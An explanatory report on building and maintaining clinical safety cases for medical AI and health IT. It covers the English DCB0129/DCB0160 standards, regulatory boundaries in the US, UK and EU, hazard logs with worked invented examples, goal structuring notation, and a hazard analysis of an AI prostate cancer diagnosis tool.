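# Safety cases for medical AI and software: contents, upkeep and adverse event reporting

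## What a safety case is and where medicine requires one

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. In medicine these systems are mostly software, such as electronic patient records, prescribing systems, programs that calculate a patient's risk of disease and, increasingly, AI that reads scans or takes notes during a consultation. The safety case sets out the reasons for the decision on whether such software may go into use, so that other people can check them.

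Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other hazardous industries, including aerospace, then adopted them. Health IT in England followed in 2009, when the National Health Service (NHS) introduced the first versions of two standards on clinical risk management.

Engineers in these industries treat test results as only one part of a safety case. Feakins and colleagues compare it with the case for an aircraft engine, which is safe to fly because of design decisions that engineers made throughout its development. Writing the argument down also exposes its assumptions, so that readers can dispute them. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, see this as the main benefit of safety cases for clinical AI.

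### The basic terms

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a tool that marks suspected lung nodules, small spots that may be early cancers, on chest X-rays. The hospital uses it on 20,000 X-rays a year, 200 of which show a cancer.

A *harm* is an injury to a patient's health, such as a cancer that doctors find a year late, when surgery can no longer cure it. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. Here the hazard is a cancer that the tool leaves unmarked, which need not lead to harm because the radiologist may see the nodule anyway. *Risk* is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A false mark that sends a healthy patient for a CT scan does less damage than a missed cancer, but it may happen far more often, so both need a rating. A *risk control* is a measure that makes a hazard less likely or its consequences less severe, such as a rule that a radiologist reads every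 X-ray in full before looking at the tool's marks. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

Suppose the invented tool marks 90% of cancers, so it marks 180 of the 200 and leaves 20 unmarked. Suppose also that radiologists act on every correct mark and find 80% of cancers when reading without help. They then catch 16 of the 20 unmarked cancers, and 4 patients a year go home with a missed cancer.

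That figure of 4 assumes that the 20 unmarked cancers are no harder for a person to see than the rest, and that radiologists still read as carefully as they did before the tool arrived. The first assumption is doubtful, because a nodule behind a rib is hard for both software and people to see. If radiologists come to trust the tool and find only half of the cancers it leaves unmarked, 10 patients go home with a missed cancer instead of 4, even though the tool's accuracy is still 90%. Whoever writes the safety case has to defend both assumptions for this hospital or change how the hospital uses the tool.

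### How it differs from a risk file, a clearance and a trial

Manufacturers of medical devices keep a risk management file under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. The file records their analysis of hazards, the controls they chose and the residual risk, so it contains much of what a safety case needs. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) compares the file with the documents that the English standards require. ISO 14971 covers risks to patients, users and the environment, while the English standards cover only risks to patients. The English standards also require a clinical safety officer, a clinician responsible for clinical risk management, whereas ISO 14971 requires only that the team have suitable clinical expertise.

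The largest practical difference is who can read the analysis. The ISO file belongs to the manufacturer, who must tell customers about residual risks in the instructions or labelling but need not show them the analysis. An English hospital can read the manufacturer's reasoning and object to it, because it has a right to the clinical safety case report, which presents the safety case at a given point such as a release.

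A regulator's clearance only permits the manufacturer to sell the device for a specific intended use. In the United States, the manufacturer of a product like the invented nodule tool usually obtains clearance by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. That finding is useful to a hospital, but it does not cover the hospital's older portable X-ray machines or its night shift, when a junior doctor may act on an X-ray hours before a radiologist reads it.

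Clinical trials supply evidence for the argument, often the best available, but they measure what happened to one group of patients under one protocol. They can also easily miss rare failures. Suppose a software fault attaches the invented tool's marks to the wrong patient's X-ray once in every 10,000 images. There is about an 82% chance that the fault would never appear in a trial of 2,000 images, yet the hospital, with 20,000 images a year, should expect it twice a year. Evidence about that hazard has to come from other sources, such as engineering tests of how the software matches images to patients.

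Habli and colleagues give a real example of a gap that may not show up in performance data. Researchers at Imperial College London built the AI Clinician, an experimental system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs to raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses 48 items from the electronic record to make a recommendation for each four-hour period. Some fluid losses never enter an electronic record, so the system could advise more fluid when any doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much. At the time of the paper, its developers had tested it only on past records. The safety of its advice depends on who is at the bedside and whether they have time to look at the patient, and a safety case has to address that directly.

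### Which software is a medical device

A manufacturer's duties depend first on whether the law treats its software as a medical device. That depends largely on what the manufacturer intends the software to be used for, though in the United States the type of data the software analyses also matters.

Under US law, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors. It must work from ordinary medical information such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision, not direct it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly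 on the software.

The invented nodule tool fails the first criterion. The FDA lists software that determines the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule as an example of a device. A sepsis alarm is also a device, even if it uses only information from the patient's record, because it gives a specific output in an emergency, when there is little time to check it. The exclusion does not cover software for patients or their carers.

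The FDA's January 2026 guidance relaxed one point. Critics had said the 2022 version imposed conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). Software that offers a single recommendation can now escape enforcement if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can qualify, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A program may draft the summary of a radiology report from the radiologist's own findings, but it remains under FDA oversight if it also analyses the image to produce those findings.

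The fourth criterion overlaps with the content of a safety case because the FDA recommends that developers describe the algorithm's data, validation and limits in plain language. In one FDA example, a developer trains software on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The software is still a device, partly because doctors cannot see how the development and validation data differed or which variables drove a recommendation. But a developer can satisfy the fourth criterion without arguing that the software is safe in any particular clinic.

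It is harder to decide whether AI note-takers, also called ambient scribes, are medical devices. They record a consultation and turn it into a transcript, summary or letter, and many run on large language models that could just as easily suggest a diagnosis. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides how device law applies to them in Great Britain, and its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July, contains nine worked examples. A product intended solely to transcribe or summarise a consultation for a clinician to review is not a device, nor is one that suggests clinical codes for conditions the speakers named aloud. A product that suggests diagnoses is a device, as is one that orders follow-up tests by itself.

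Two of the nine examples describe note-takers with identical functions, but only the second is a medical device, because its manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A product promoted as having an "insights" feature that offers diagnoses is also a device, even if it displays a disclaimer. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected that regulators could treat similar technologies differently depending on how companies market them. This objection is reasonable, because leaving an allergy out of the notes is equally dangerous however the product is marketed. The MHRA partly answers it by expecting manufacturers to design products that stay within their stated purpose and to reassess them whenever they add a feature.

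The status of ambient scribes is less settled outside Great Britain. The MHRA guidance does not cover Northern Ireland, where the EU device regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, applies. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes* points to continuing uncertainty about how the EU will interpret that regulation for these products. Chakraborty and Setty (2026), in *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act*, argue that an ambient scribe is not currently a device in the EU, but that a scribe affecting how clinicians interpret or prioritise medical data would be a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act. The FDA's decision support guidance gives no example of an ambient scribe. US law separately excludes administrative support software from its definition of a device, and plain transcription fits most naturally under that exclusion.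 A scribe that recommends treatment would have to meet the four criteria to be excluded.

### Who must produce a safety case

England requires a safety case from both the manufacturer of a health IT system and the organisation that deploys it, such as a hospital, practice or other care provider. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to deploying organisations. The legal duty falls on public bodies that provide health or adult social care in England, and on private providers working under arrangements with them. It affects manufacturers indirectly, because DCB0160 requires buyers to ensure that their suppliers comply with DCB0129, as NHS Digital's *Applicability of DCB 0129 and DCB 0160* explains.

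The Health and Social Care Act 2012 originally required these bodies to "have regard to" such standards. An amendment in force since 7 July 2025 changed this to "must comply", and another, in force since 5 February 2026, allows the duty to extend to IT providers. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, care bodies still need only have regard to the current versions, which date from 2018, but future revisions are likely to use the stronger powers.

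The standards cover publicly funded products that influence the direct care of patients in real time or close to it. NHS Digital's *Step by step guidance* therefore leaves out wellbeing apps and software for population statistics. The standards cover a medical device only if it is part of a health IT system, so they apply to a heart-risk calculator inside a family doctor's record system but not to dosing software inside an infusion pump. Shahidipour also excludes standalone device software, even when an NHS hospital uses it.

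On that reading, the invented nodule tool needs an English safety case if it runs inside the hospital's record or image-reporting system, but not if radiologists open it as a separate program. A note-taker that only transcribes does need one, even though it is not a medical device. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells hospitals to complete the DCB0160 documents and check that the supplier has completed DCB0129. It also states that safety requirements apply to every digital product in the NHS, device or not, which is hard to reconcile with Shahidipour's exclusion. A cautious hospital would ask for a safety case either way, and NHS Digital recommends both standards for all digital health products except software built into a physical device. The boundary may change again, because NHS England's consultation covers whether the standards should apply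 to medical devices at all, as the health technology news service HTN reports.

The United States and the European Union require most of the same content in other forms. A US device manufacturer must run a quality system, control its design process and analyse risks, but the FDA generally does not ask for a single document that uses the evidence to argue that the device is safe. Infusion pumps are the best-known exception. In the EU, a manufacturer compiles technical documentation that includes its risk management and clinical evidence. The AI Act adds data governance and human oversight requirements for high-risk systems, and Chakraborty and Setty expect most AI for diagnosis, monitoring or treatment to be classed as high-risk. The Act also places duties on deployers, including hospitals. Neither the US nor the EU has an equivalent of DCB0160, which requires a hospital to make its own safety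 case for its own wards.

### What the manufacturer knows and what the hospital knows

England's two safety cases reflect what the manufacturer and the hospital each know. The manufacturer of the invented nodule tool knows which X-rays trained the model, how it performed in tests and which kinds of nodule it tends to miss. It does not know how many radiologists a particular hospital has on a Sunday. The hospital knows its patients, machines and staffing, but cannot inspect the model.

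Only the hospital can carry out some of the risk controls that a manufacturer's safety argument relies on, such as having a radiologist read every X-ray in full. Shahidipour calls these transferred risk controls. The manufacturer must tell the hospital about them, and the hospital must assess them and put them into practice. If nobody carries out a transferred control, the manufacturer's argument is false in practice, even though the written version hasn't changed.

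For AI, human review is the control that manufacturers most often transfer, and Habli and colleagues doubt that it can be relied on heavily. Clinicians gain little from the software if they form an independent opinion each time, and they no longer act as a check on it if they accept its advice without doing so. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody can assure the software in isolation, because the system now includes the clinician.

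The MHRA's decision on note-takers leaves more of this work to hospitals, because the maker of a product that is not a medical device does not have a device manufacturer's duties to monitor it and report serious incidents to the regulator. NHS England's letter accompanying the decision, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), lists what hospital boards should assure for themselves. Clinicians must review and approve any output before anyone relies on it for care. The hospital must have a way to notice when a new function changes a product's legal status, and its contracts should give it the right to monitor performance and address new risks, including when the supplier updates the AI model. NHS England's scribing guidance adds that a hospital should collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer's.

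## The documents and the argument that make up a safety case

DCB0129 and DCB0160 require the manufacturer and the hospital to keep matching sets of documents: a clinical risk management plan, a hazard log, a clinical safety case report and a log of safety incidents. The current DCB0129 took effect on 1 July 2018 and brought medical devices into its scope, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018). The consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026.

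### What each document contains

The standards set requirements and leave the method to each organisation. The *Clinical Safety of Health IT Systems Policy* (2020) from BSMHFT, an NHS mental health trust in Birmingham and Solihull, describes how that trust meets DCB0160.

The *clinical risk management plan* comes first. It describes the system and the clinical setting, schedules the safety work for each phase of the system's life, and names who will do the work and who may approve it. It also sets the criteria for rating and accepting risks, because a team that chose them after seeing its ratings could pick a threshold that accepted every hazard. The clinical safety officer approves the plan before anyone uses it.

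In the *hazard log*, the team applies those criteria to each hazard, with one hazard per row. The team updates the log for as long as the system is in use and issues a fixed copy with each safety case report, so that readers can see which ratings the report was based on.

A group usually writes the hazard log. The *Nursing Care Needs Standard Clinical Safety Case Report* (2023) describes how the Professional Record Standards Body (PRSB), which writes standards for care records, produced a log for a standard on what nurses record when they first assess a patient. Clinicians, data specialists and a patient lead met for three one-hour workshops over about three weeks. They identified 5 hazards with 36 possible causes, and the clinical safety officer then reviewed their log.

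The *clinical safety case report* summarises what the organisation knows about the clinical risks, how it assessed them and what it found. It also lists the residual risks and any limits they place on use. BSMHFT wants the report to be readable, so a printout of the log would not be enough.

BSMHFT compares the clinical risk management file, which holds all the records, to a filing cabinet. The safety case is the way someone has organised and cross-referenced the papers inside, and the report is what that person takes out to show a reader on a particular day. The report may have gaps, provided it identifies the evidence still to come. The policy advises teams to work out the argument early, because a team that leaves it until the end may find that its tests do not support the claims it needs to make.

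The *safety incident management log* covers only incidents that created a clinical risk or could have done so. Each entry records who reported the incident and when, what happened, the system's configuration, the clinical risk, the response and the cause. It also records the date when short-term measures made the system safe and the date when a permanent fix closed the incident. If the invented nodule tool began attaching marks to the wrong patients, the hospital could make it safe within an hour by switching it off, while the manufacturer might need weeks to correct the software. Incidents feed back into the hazard log, where they may reveal a new cause or show that a rating was too low.

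### One row of the hazard log

An invented hospital, larger than the one in the earlier example, takes 40,000 chest X-rays a year, 400 of which show a nodule. The invented tool marks 90% of those nodules and leaves 40 unmarked. As before, radiologists act on every correct mark. They find 80% of the unmarked nodules if they read the X-ray in full before seeing any marks, but only half if the marks are on the screen from the start.

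The row below uses the fields in BSMHFT's template and the NHS scales for severity and likelihood that PRSB reproduces.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard number | H1 |
| Hazard name | Nodule missed |
| Hazard description | The tool leaves a visible nodule unmarked |
| Potential clinical impact | A patient with early lung cancer goes home without follow-up, and doctors find the cancer too late to cure it |
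| Possible causes | A rib hides part of the nodule; a portable machine produces a poor image; the X-ray never reaches the tool |
| Existing controls | A radiologist reports every chest X-ray |
| Initial severity | Major |
| Initial likelihood | Medium (radiologists also miss the nodule in 20 of 400 patients a year) |
| Initial risk rating | 3 |
| Additional controls: design | The viewer hides the marks until the radiologist has recorded a first reading, and warns if the tool has not run |
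| Additional controls: test | The hospital runs the tool on its own past X-rays, including those from portable machines |
| Additional controls: training | Radiologists study examples of nodules that the tool tends to miss |
| Additional controls: business process change | Ward doctors do not treat an unmarked X-ray as normal until a radiologist has reported it |
| Residual severity | Major |
| Residual likelihood | Low (radiologists also miss the nodule in 8 of 400 patients a year) |
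| Residual risk rating | 3 |
| Action and owner | Finish the test on past X-rays; lead radiologist |
| Hazard status | Transferred |

A hazard is "open" while the manufacturer still has work to do, "transferred" when the manufacturer has finished but the hospital has not, and "closed" when both have finished.

The rating comes from a grid that combines five levels of severity with five of likelihood to give a score from 1 to 5. "Major" covers the death of a single patient. A major harm scores 3 whether its likelihood is medium or low, so the additional controls cut the missed nodules from 20 a year to 8 without changing the score. Four of the five hazards in PRSB's log also started at 3 and stayed there. A score of 3 means the risk is undesirable and the organisation may accept it only if reducing it further is impractical, but the row does not show whether it is.

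The likelihoods in the row also depend on what the team counts. They describe the chance of a miss for one patient who has a nodule. The hospital is almost certain to miss at least one nodule every year, so a team that counted misses across the hospital over a year would choose "very high" and get a 5, which is unacceptable. The NHS scale defines likelihood in words such as "possible", without numbers or a period of time, so the team has to record what it counted.

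Teams also differ in how they fill in the "Existing controls" field. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) reports that the question of what to include comes up on every one of the 25 or more courses the consultancy runs each year. BSMHFT counts a control as existing if it is in place now and will remain after the system goes live. Radiologists at the invented hospital already read every X-ray in full, so a team could list full reading as an existing control. The initial figure would then be 8 missed nodules, and hiding the marks would appear to achieve nothing. But the tool may weaken that control by leading radiologists to rely on the marks. The row therefore lists only the radiologist's report on every X-ray as an existing control, and the full first reading as something the hospital has to protect.

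PRSB used a newer NHS template that rates each cause of a hazard separately and gives the hazard the score of its worst cause. This makes it easier to see which control addresses which cause, but it can hide what happens when two causes occur together.

### What the hospital adds

NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* explains that the manufacturer must present its findings to the organisation that adopts the product. Suppliers under some NHS contracts must submit their plan, safety case report and hazard log for assessment. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires these documents to be good enough for a deploying organisation to make its own informed risk assessment.

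The hospital then looks for hazards and for assumptions about clinical use, and checks them against its own circumstances. For example, the manufacturer of the invented tool may have assumed that a radiologist reads each X-ray before anyone acts on it, but that is not true on the hospital's night shift. The hospital either changes the night-shift workflow or adds a hazard to its log.

Integration raises different questions, because the X-ray has to reach the tool and the tool's marks have to return to the right patient's record. BSMHFT also expects the trust to check that the supplier has considered every third-party product inside the system and establish who is responsible for the risks when one of those products changes. In an AI system, a third-party product may be a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model made by another company.

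Staff need training in what the tool cannot do and a fallback for when it stops working. If the invented tool's server fails without warning, every X-ray appears without marks, just as it would if the tool had found nothing. The hospital therefore needs a visible alert, a rule for how staff work during the outage and a way to recheck the X-rays the tool never processed.

Sometimes a manufacturer has no safety case to pass on. Under NHS England's edition of the compliance guide, care providers should not adopt a product that does not meet the standards. Birmingham and Solihull Mental Health NHS Foundation Trust, however, lets an executive authorise such a product if its benefits outweigh the risk to patients. The trust may then have to produce the missing safety material itself. This would be very difficult for an AI model, because a hospital cannot reconstruct from outside how the manufacturer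 chose and labelled the training data.

A complete set of documents can still leave the hospital with most of the work of reducing risk. PRSB scored 26 of its 36 causes at 3 after controls and passed them on to the organisations that build and deploy the systems, because it had no power to reduce them further. It states that the accompanying guidance on system issues should become a requirement for those organisations.

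Some suppliers help hospitals with this step. Concentric's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* is a part-written report for hospitals that use the company's digital consent forms. Hospitals can fill in one section by filtering Concentric's hazard log for the controls they must carry out locally, which makes those controls harder to overlook. But the template also includes a ready-made sentence stating that all the hazards are acceptable or tolerable and need no further mitigation. A hospital that left this sentence in without doing its own assessment would complete the report without having made its own safety case.

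### Drawing the argument

A hazard log lists controls without explaining why they are enough. Many engineers set out that explanation as a diagram in *goal structuring notation*, which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British network of safety engineers, publishes the current definition in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

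In this notation a *goal* is a claim, written as a full sentence that could be true or false. A *strategy* describes how a group of smaller goals supports a larger one. *Evidence*, which SCSC calls a "solution", is a reference to something like a test report. The reference is not itself a claim, so every piece of evidence must sit under a goal that states what it is supposed to prove. *Context* limits what a goal covers, for example to one version of the software. An *assumption* is a statement the writer deliberately leaves unsupported, and everything below it in the diagram depends on it.

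Arrows connect these elements and must never form a loop, because a goal would then support itself. A small diamond marks a goal that the writer has not yet developed. SCSC says that drawing an argument this way does not make it true, and recommends that reviewers test the diagram with counter-arguments.

A small part of the invented hospital's argument could look like this:

- Goal 1: The tool is acceptably safe as an aid to radiologists who read adult chest X-rays at this hospital.
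  - Context: one version of the software, 40,000 chest X-rays a year, 400 of them with a nodule, and the current hazard log.
  - Strategy: show that the hospital has dealt with every hazard in the log.
  - Goal 2: The hospital has reduced the risk from H1, "nodule missed", as far as is practicable.
    - Assumption: radiologists act on every correct mark, and a full first reading finds 80% of the nodules that the tool leaves unmarked.
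    - Goal 3: The tool marks at least 90% of the nodules on this hospital's X-rays. Evidence: results on the hospital's own past X-rays, with separate figures for portable machines.
    - Goal 4: Radiologists read every X-ray in full before they see the marks. Evidence: test results for the viewer, and an audit of first readings.
    - Goal 5: Staff know at once when the tool has not run. Evidence: the record of a rehearsed outage.
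    - Goal 6: No further control is practicable. Evidence: a comparison of the other options and their costs.
  - Goal 7: The hazard log is complete. (Not yet developed.)

Despotou, Ryan and colleagues (2017), in *A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services*, built an argument of this kind for a hospital emergency department, under the predecessor of DCB0160. They too used the hazard log as context and left its completeness to a separate argument, which was outside the paper's scope. Goal 7 is hard to support because nothing in the log shows that a hazard has been missed.

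Their example also separates a control from the evidence for it. For mistakes in prescribing, they proposed written guidance, an electronic alert and a review by another clinician, so that a mistake would go uncaught only if all three failed. A decision to introduce an alert shows only what the hospital intends. The hospital also needs the system's specification and test results to show that the alert exists and works, and a current operating procedure to show that it has introduced the review. Much of the evidence about the alert comes from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer cannot supply it, the hospital has to justify its claim in another way. Despotou and colleagues judged the method only on their own experience of applying it, so their paper does not show that it makes care safer.

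### What the argument adds to the log

In the invented hospital's log, H1 still scores 3 after all the controls, and the hospital may accept that score only if further reduction is impractical. It has to defend that claim under Goal 6. If a second radiologist read every X-ray and found 80% of the 8 nodules that still go unnoticed, about 6 more patients a year would get follow-up, but this would take 40,000 extra readings. The hospital might reasonably decide that its radiologists can do more good elsewhere. It records that decision in the argument, so a reviewer can suggest an option that takes fewer readings, such as a second reading only for heavy smokers.

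When a risk remains above the acceptable level and no further reduction is practicable, BSMHFT's process requires the team to weigh the risk against the clinical benefit. If the benefit does not justify the risk, the trust reconsiders the project. Without the tool, the invented hospital's radiologists would find 80% of the 400 nodules and miss 80 a year. The next table shows how many they would miss with the tool, depending on whether Goals 3 and 4 are true.

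| Share of nodules the tool marks | Radiologists read every X-ray in full first | Radiologists look only at the marks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 missed | 40 missed |
| 75% | 20 missed | 100 missed |

If only one of the two goals is false, the hospital still misses far fewer than 80 nodules. If both are false, it misses 100, and its patients would have been better off without the tool. A log that rates each cause separately and keeps the worst score would not show this unless the team had entered the combination as a separate cause. The two failures could well occur together, for example on a busy night when staff use portable machines and have little time for a full reading.

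Readers can also use the argument to see which evidence matters most. The manufacturer's figure of 90% comes from its own test images, so Goal 3 depends on the test listed as unfinished in the log. Until the lead radiologist completes that test, the hospital does not know which row of the table applies to it.

### Separating the technical case from the clinical case

The English standards divide the work between two organisations. *Separating Technological and Clinical Safety Assurance for Medical Devices* (Deevy, de Moraes Machado and colleagues, 2023) proposes dividing it by subject instead. Its example is a machine that uses focused ultrasound to destroy diseased tissue, such as fibroids in the womb. Patients can respond differently to the same dose, and doctors can use the machine on several parts of the body, so a single argument that covers every combination becomes very complicated.

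They therefore write two linked cases. The technical case is the argument that the device, considered purely as a machine, delivers the right energy to the right place. The clinical case is the argument that this energy treats a particular condition safely and effectively in patients. The clinical case may refer to the technical case, but not the other way round, so one technical case can support several clinical cases. The manufacturer can then add a new treatment without reopening the technical case, provided the machine is already capable of it. The idea comes from the nuclear industry, where many countries require a plant's safety systems to be separate from its control systems.

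Deevy and colleagues believe that this reduces complexity, but they present only the top level of each case and do not measure whether reviewers find more errors or finish sooner. Two of the six authors work for the company that makes the machine.

The line between the technical and clinical cases is harder to draw for AI. An ultrasound machine's output can be measured without a patient, whereas the nodule tool's 90% depends on whose X-rays it reads. A hospital that used more portable machines or saw smaller nodules would get a different figure from the same software. The technical case for the invented tool could contain the argument that the software handles images correctly and reaches 90% on a specified set of test X-rays. The clinical case would address whether it reaches 90% at a particular hospital. This division would still be useful because it would prevent the manufacturer's test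 result from being used in place of evidence about local patients.

### Adding explanations of the model's output

In the review of the English standards, NHS England acknowledges that the current versions do not adequately address the risks of AI. All 11 focus groups it held in 2025 named AI governance among the gaps.

Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes to fill part of this gap with explainability evidence, which shows which features of the input led a model to its output. The proposal requires no new documents. The team would record in the hazard log which inputs the model relies on overall while identifying hazards, and add explanations of individual predictions to the safety file during testing. Clinicians would then check whether they can understand the explanations, and a summary would go into the safety case at release. After release, the manufacturer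 would watch for changes in the explanations, which could mean the model has begun to rely on different information.

Gigiu illustrates this with a simulated model that predicts sepsis. An analysis with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction, shows the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count. It gives little weight to lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, or to breathing rate. The team records a new hazard, that the model may miss patients with unusual symptoms. They then retrain the model on additional data. A second analysis shows a better balance between the inputs, and the team adds both results to the safety case.

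The example shows where such evidence would go, but not whether it would protect patients. It doesn't report how many sepsis cases the model caught before and after retraining, and a model can weigh its inputs more evenly without catching more cases. Researchers also dispute how faithfully these methods reflect what a model does. Gigiu accepts this and uses explanations to support performance and safety tests, never to replace them.

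Part of the reasoning behind the proposal applies poorly to the invented nodule tool. Gigiu argues that AI needs different evidence partly because the same input can produce different outputs. Language models often do this because they usually choose their words with some randomness, but an image model with fixed settings normally gives the same marks for the same X-ray. Explanations could still help. For example, a heat map of the areas that influenced the tool might show that it responds to the label printed by a portable machine instead of to the lung, and the team could log that as a hazard before any patient was harmed. Explanations would help less with H1, because a heat map is most useful for explaining a mark the tool has made, and a missed nodule has none.

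## Finding and rating the hazards: a prostate cancer tool in a hospital

A hazard log covers only the hazards its writers thought of, so a hospital needs a methodical way to look for them. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team did this for the Paige Prostate Suite, AI software that helps pathologists examine prostate biopsies. Three NHS trusts were using the software in a study, and the paper uses one of them as its example.

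The paper deals mainly with two of the suite's three modules. The detection module labels each digitised slide of tissue as suspicious for cancer or not. On a suspicious slide, it also marks one *focus of interest*, the point most likely to contain cancer, and produces a *tissue map*, an overlay that obscures the tissue the module classifies as harmless. The grading module then measures the tumour and estimates its Gleason score, the sum of two grades for how abnormal the cancer's glands look. The score normally runs from 6, for the least aggressive cancers, to 10.

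Regulators had already assessed both modules. The FDA approved the detection module only as a second reader, so pathologists must make their own judgement before they see its output. Its UK and European markings also allow pathologists to see the output while they are reading the slide, and the trusts used it that way. The grading module has UK and European markings but no FDA approval.

### Mapping the workflow

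The team began with a diagram of the clinical workflow. A clinician takes the biopsies, and the laboratory cuts, stains and scans them. The software analyses every slide with the standard stain. The pathologist opens the slide on a screen and can click an "AI button" to reveal the output before writing the diagnosis.

A second diagram showed how the data flows. The laboratory's information system selects prostate slides by their specimen and stain codes. The hospital did not want the software to have direct access to patients' identities, so the hospital removes them before sending the slides and matches each result to the patient when the result comes back. Another program translates messages between the two systems.

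The three trusts connected the software differently. One linked it directly to the laboratory system, one connected it through a specimen tracking system, and one uploaded a batch of images to the cloud every day. A list of technical causes from one trust would therefore be incomplete at another, even though all three run the same model with the same settings.

### Deriving eight hazards from five guide words

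The team used SHARD, which adapts an older method called HAZOP to computer systems. For each flow of information in the diagram, a team using it asks what would happen if the information were missing (*omission*), appeared when it should not (*commission*), or were *early*, *late* or *incorrect*. People with clinical, machine learning and safety backgrounds applied these guide words to the software's output. The table gives the hazards they found and the ratings they later agreed on. It keeps their numbering, so its H1 is not the missed nodule labelled H1 in the invented hospital's log.

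| Guide word | Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | H1: the software finds no cancer on a slide that contains it | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Commission | H2: the software flags a slide that contains no cancer | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Incorrect | H3: the slide contains cancer, but the focus of interest is on harmless tissue | Low | Negligible | Minor |
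| Incorrect | H4: the tissue map leaves out part of the cancer | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Incorrect | H5: the tissue map includes harmless tissue as well as the cancer | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
| Incorrect | H6: the tissue map highlights only harmless tissue | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Incorrect | H7: the Gleason score differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| Late | H8: the output is delayed | Low | Negligible | Minor |

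The team identified no hazards under "early" because it saw no practical meaning in an early output. It identified five under "incorrect", because a slide can have the right label while another part of the output is wrong.

The team did not count it as a hazard if the focus of interest landed on a real cancer but not the most aggressive one, because the focus is meant to show where cancer is most certain. They also did not list a wrong tumour length separately, because the software calculates the length from the tissue map. They worded H7 as "differs" instead of "is wrong" because experts often disagree about Gleason scores. H7 therefore also includes cases in which the software is right and the pathologist is wrong.

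The team then applied the guide words to the technical workflow to find causes, with help from the pathology department's IT manager. The software might fail to process a slide or might return the result late, either of which leads to H8. A slide might also be linked to the wrong patient, which can lead to H1 or H2. Other causes come from the model and its images. An out-of-focus slide can produce a false negative, and biopsy cores that lie too close together can make the tissue map cover too much.

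### From a slide to a patient

The software assesses individual slides, but a patient's diagnosis is based on several. At this hospital, a clinician takes samples from several parts of the prostate. The laboratory sets each sample in wax, cuts it at three levels, and puts two levels on one slide and the third on another. Pathologists decide whether each sample contains cancer and then combine the results into one diagnosis. If the software misses cancer on one slide, the patient can still get the right diagnosis from another.

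Suppose that software misses 10% of slides with cancer and that its errors on different slides are unrelated. It would miss all the cancer in 1 of every 10 patients who have one cancerous slide, but in only 1 of every 1,000 who have three. In practice the errors are likely to be related, because slides from the same block show nearly the same tissue, so the extra slides would probably help less than these figures suggest.

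A missed slide can matter even if the pathologist finds cancer on another slide. This hospital reports the highest Gleason score from any sample, so missing the slide with the most aggressive cancer could make the patient's disease look milder than it is.

Jia and colleagues describe three patients from the deployment, all of whom had cancer:

- *Patient A* had a slide of inflamed but harmless tissue that the software labelled as cancer with a Gleason score of 6 (H2). Another sample contained a Gleason 7 cancer, so the error did not create a false diagnosis.
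- *Patient B* had a slide that the software correctly flagged, but the focus of interest was on harmless tissue (H3). The tissue map did cover the real cancer, an area of 0.6 mm, along with some harmless tissue (H5).
- *Patient C* had a slide that the software scored as Gleason 8. The pathologist scored it as 7 because most of the glands were well formed (H7).

These cases show that four of the hazards occur in practice, but not how often. No case is a false negative or involves a patient without cancer, so the cases do not include the errors that could do the most harm.

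### Rating the risks

The team wrote its own scales and combined them in a three-by-four matrix:

| Probability | Negligible severity | Minor severity | Moderate severity | Significant severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Minor | Moderate | Major | Major |
| Medium | Minor | Moderate | Moderate | Major |
| Low | Minor | Minor | Minor | Moderate |

"Significant" severity means death or permanent harm, and "moderate" severity means a severe injury from which the patient should recover. A risk rated minor needs no further action. The hospital may accept a moderate risk only if it can show that the benefits outweigh it, and it must reduce a major risk.

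The team rated H1 as low in probability and significant in severity, because a missed cancer can delay treatment until it is too late. Together, these ratings make H1 a moderate risk. Yet the paper describes moderate risks as those where "non-serious injury" is possible, which does not fit a hazard that can lead to death. The scale is also too coarse to separate H1 from H2. The team considered false positives more likely than false negatives, since Paige designed the software to avoid missing cancer, but it rated the probability of both as "low".

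H8 has a severity rating of negligible because pathologists can report without the software. This is reasonable if they know the output is missing. The listed controls include error messages, and their effectiveness matters more than the clinical rating suggests.

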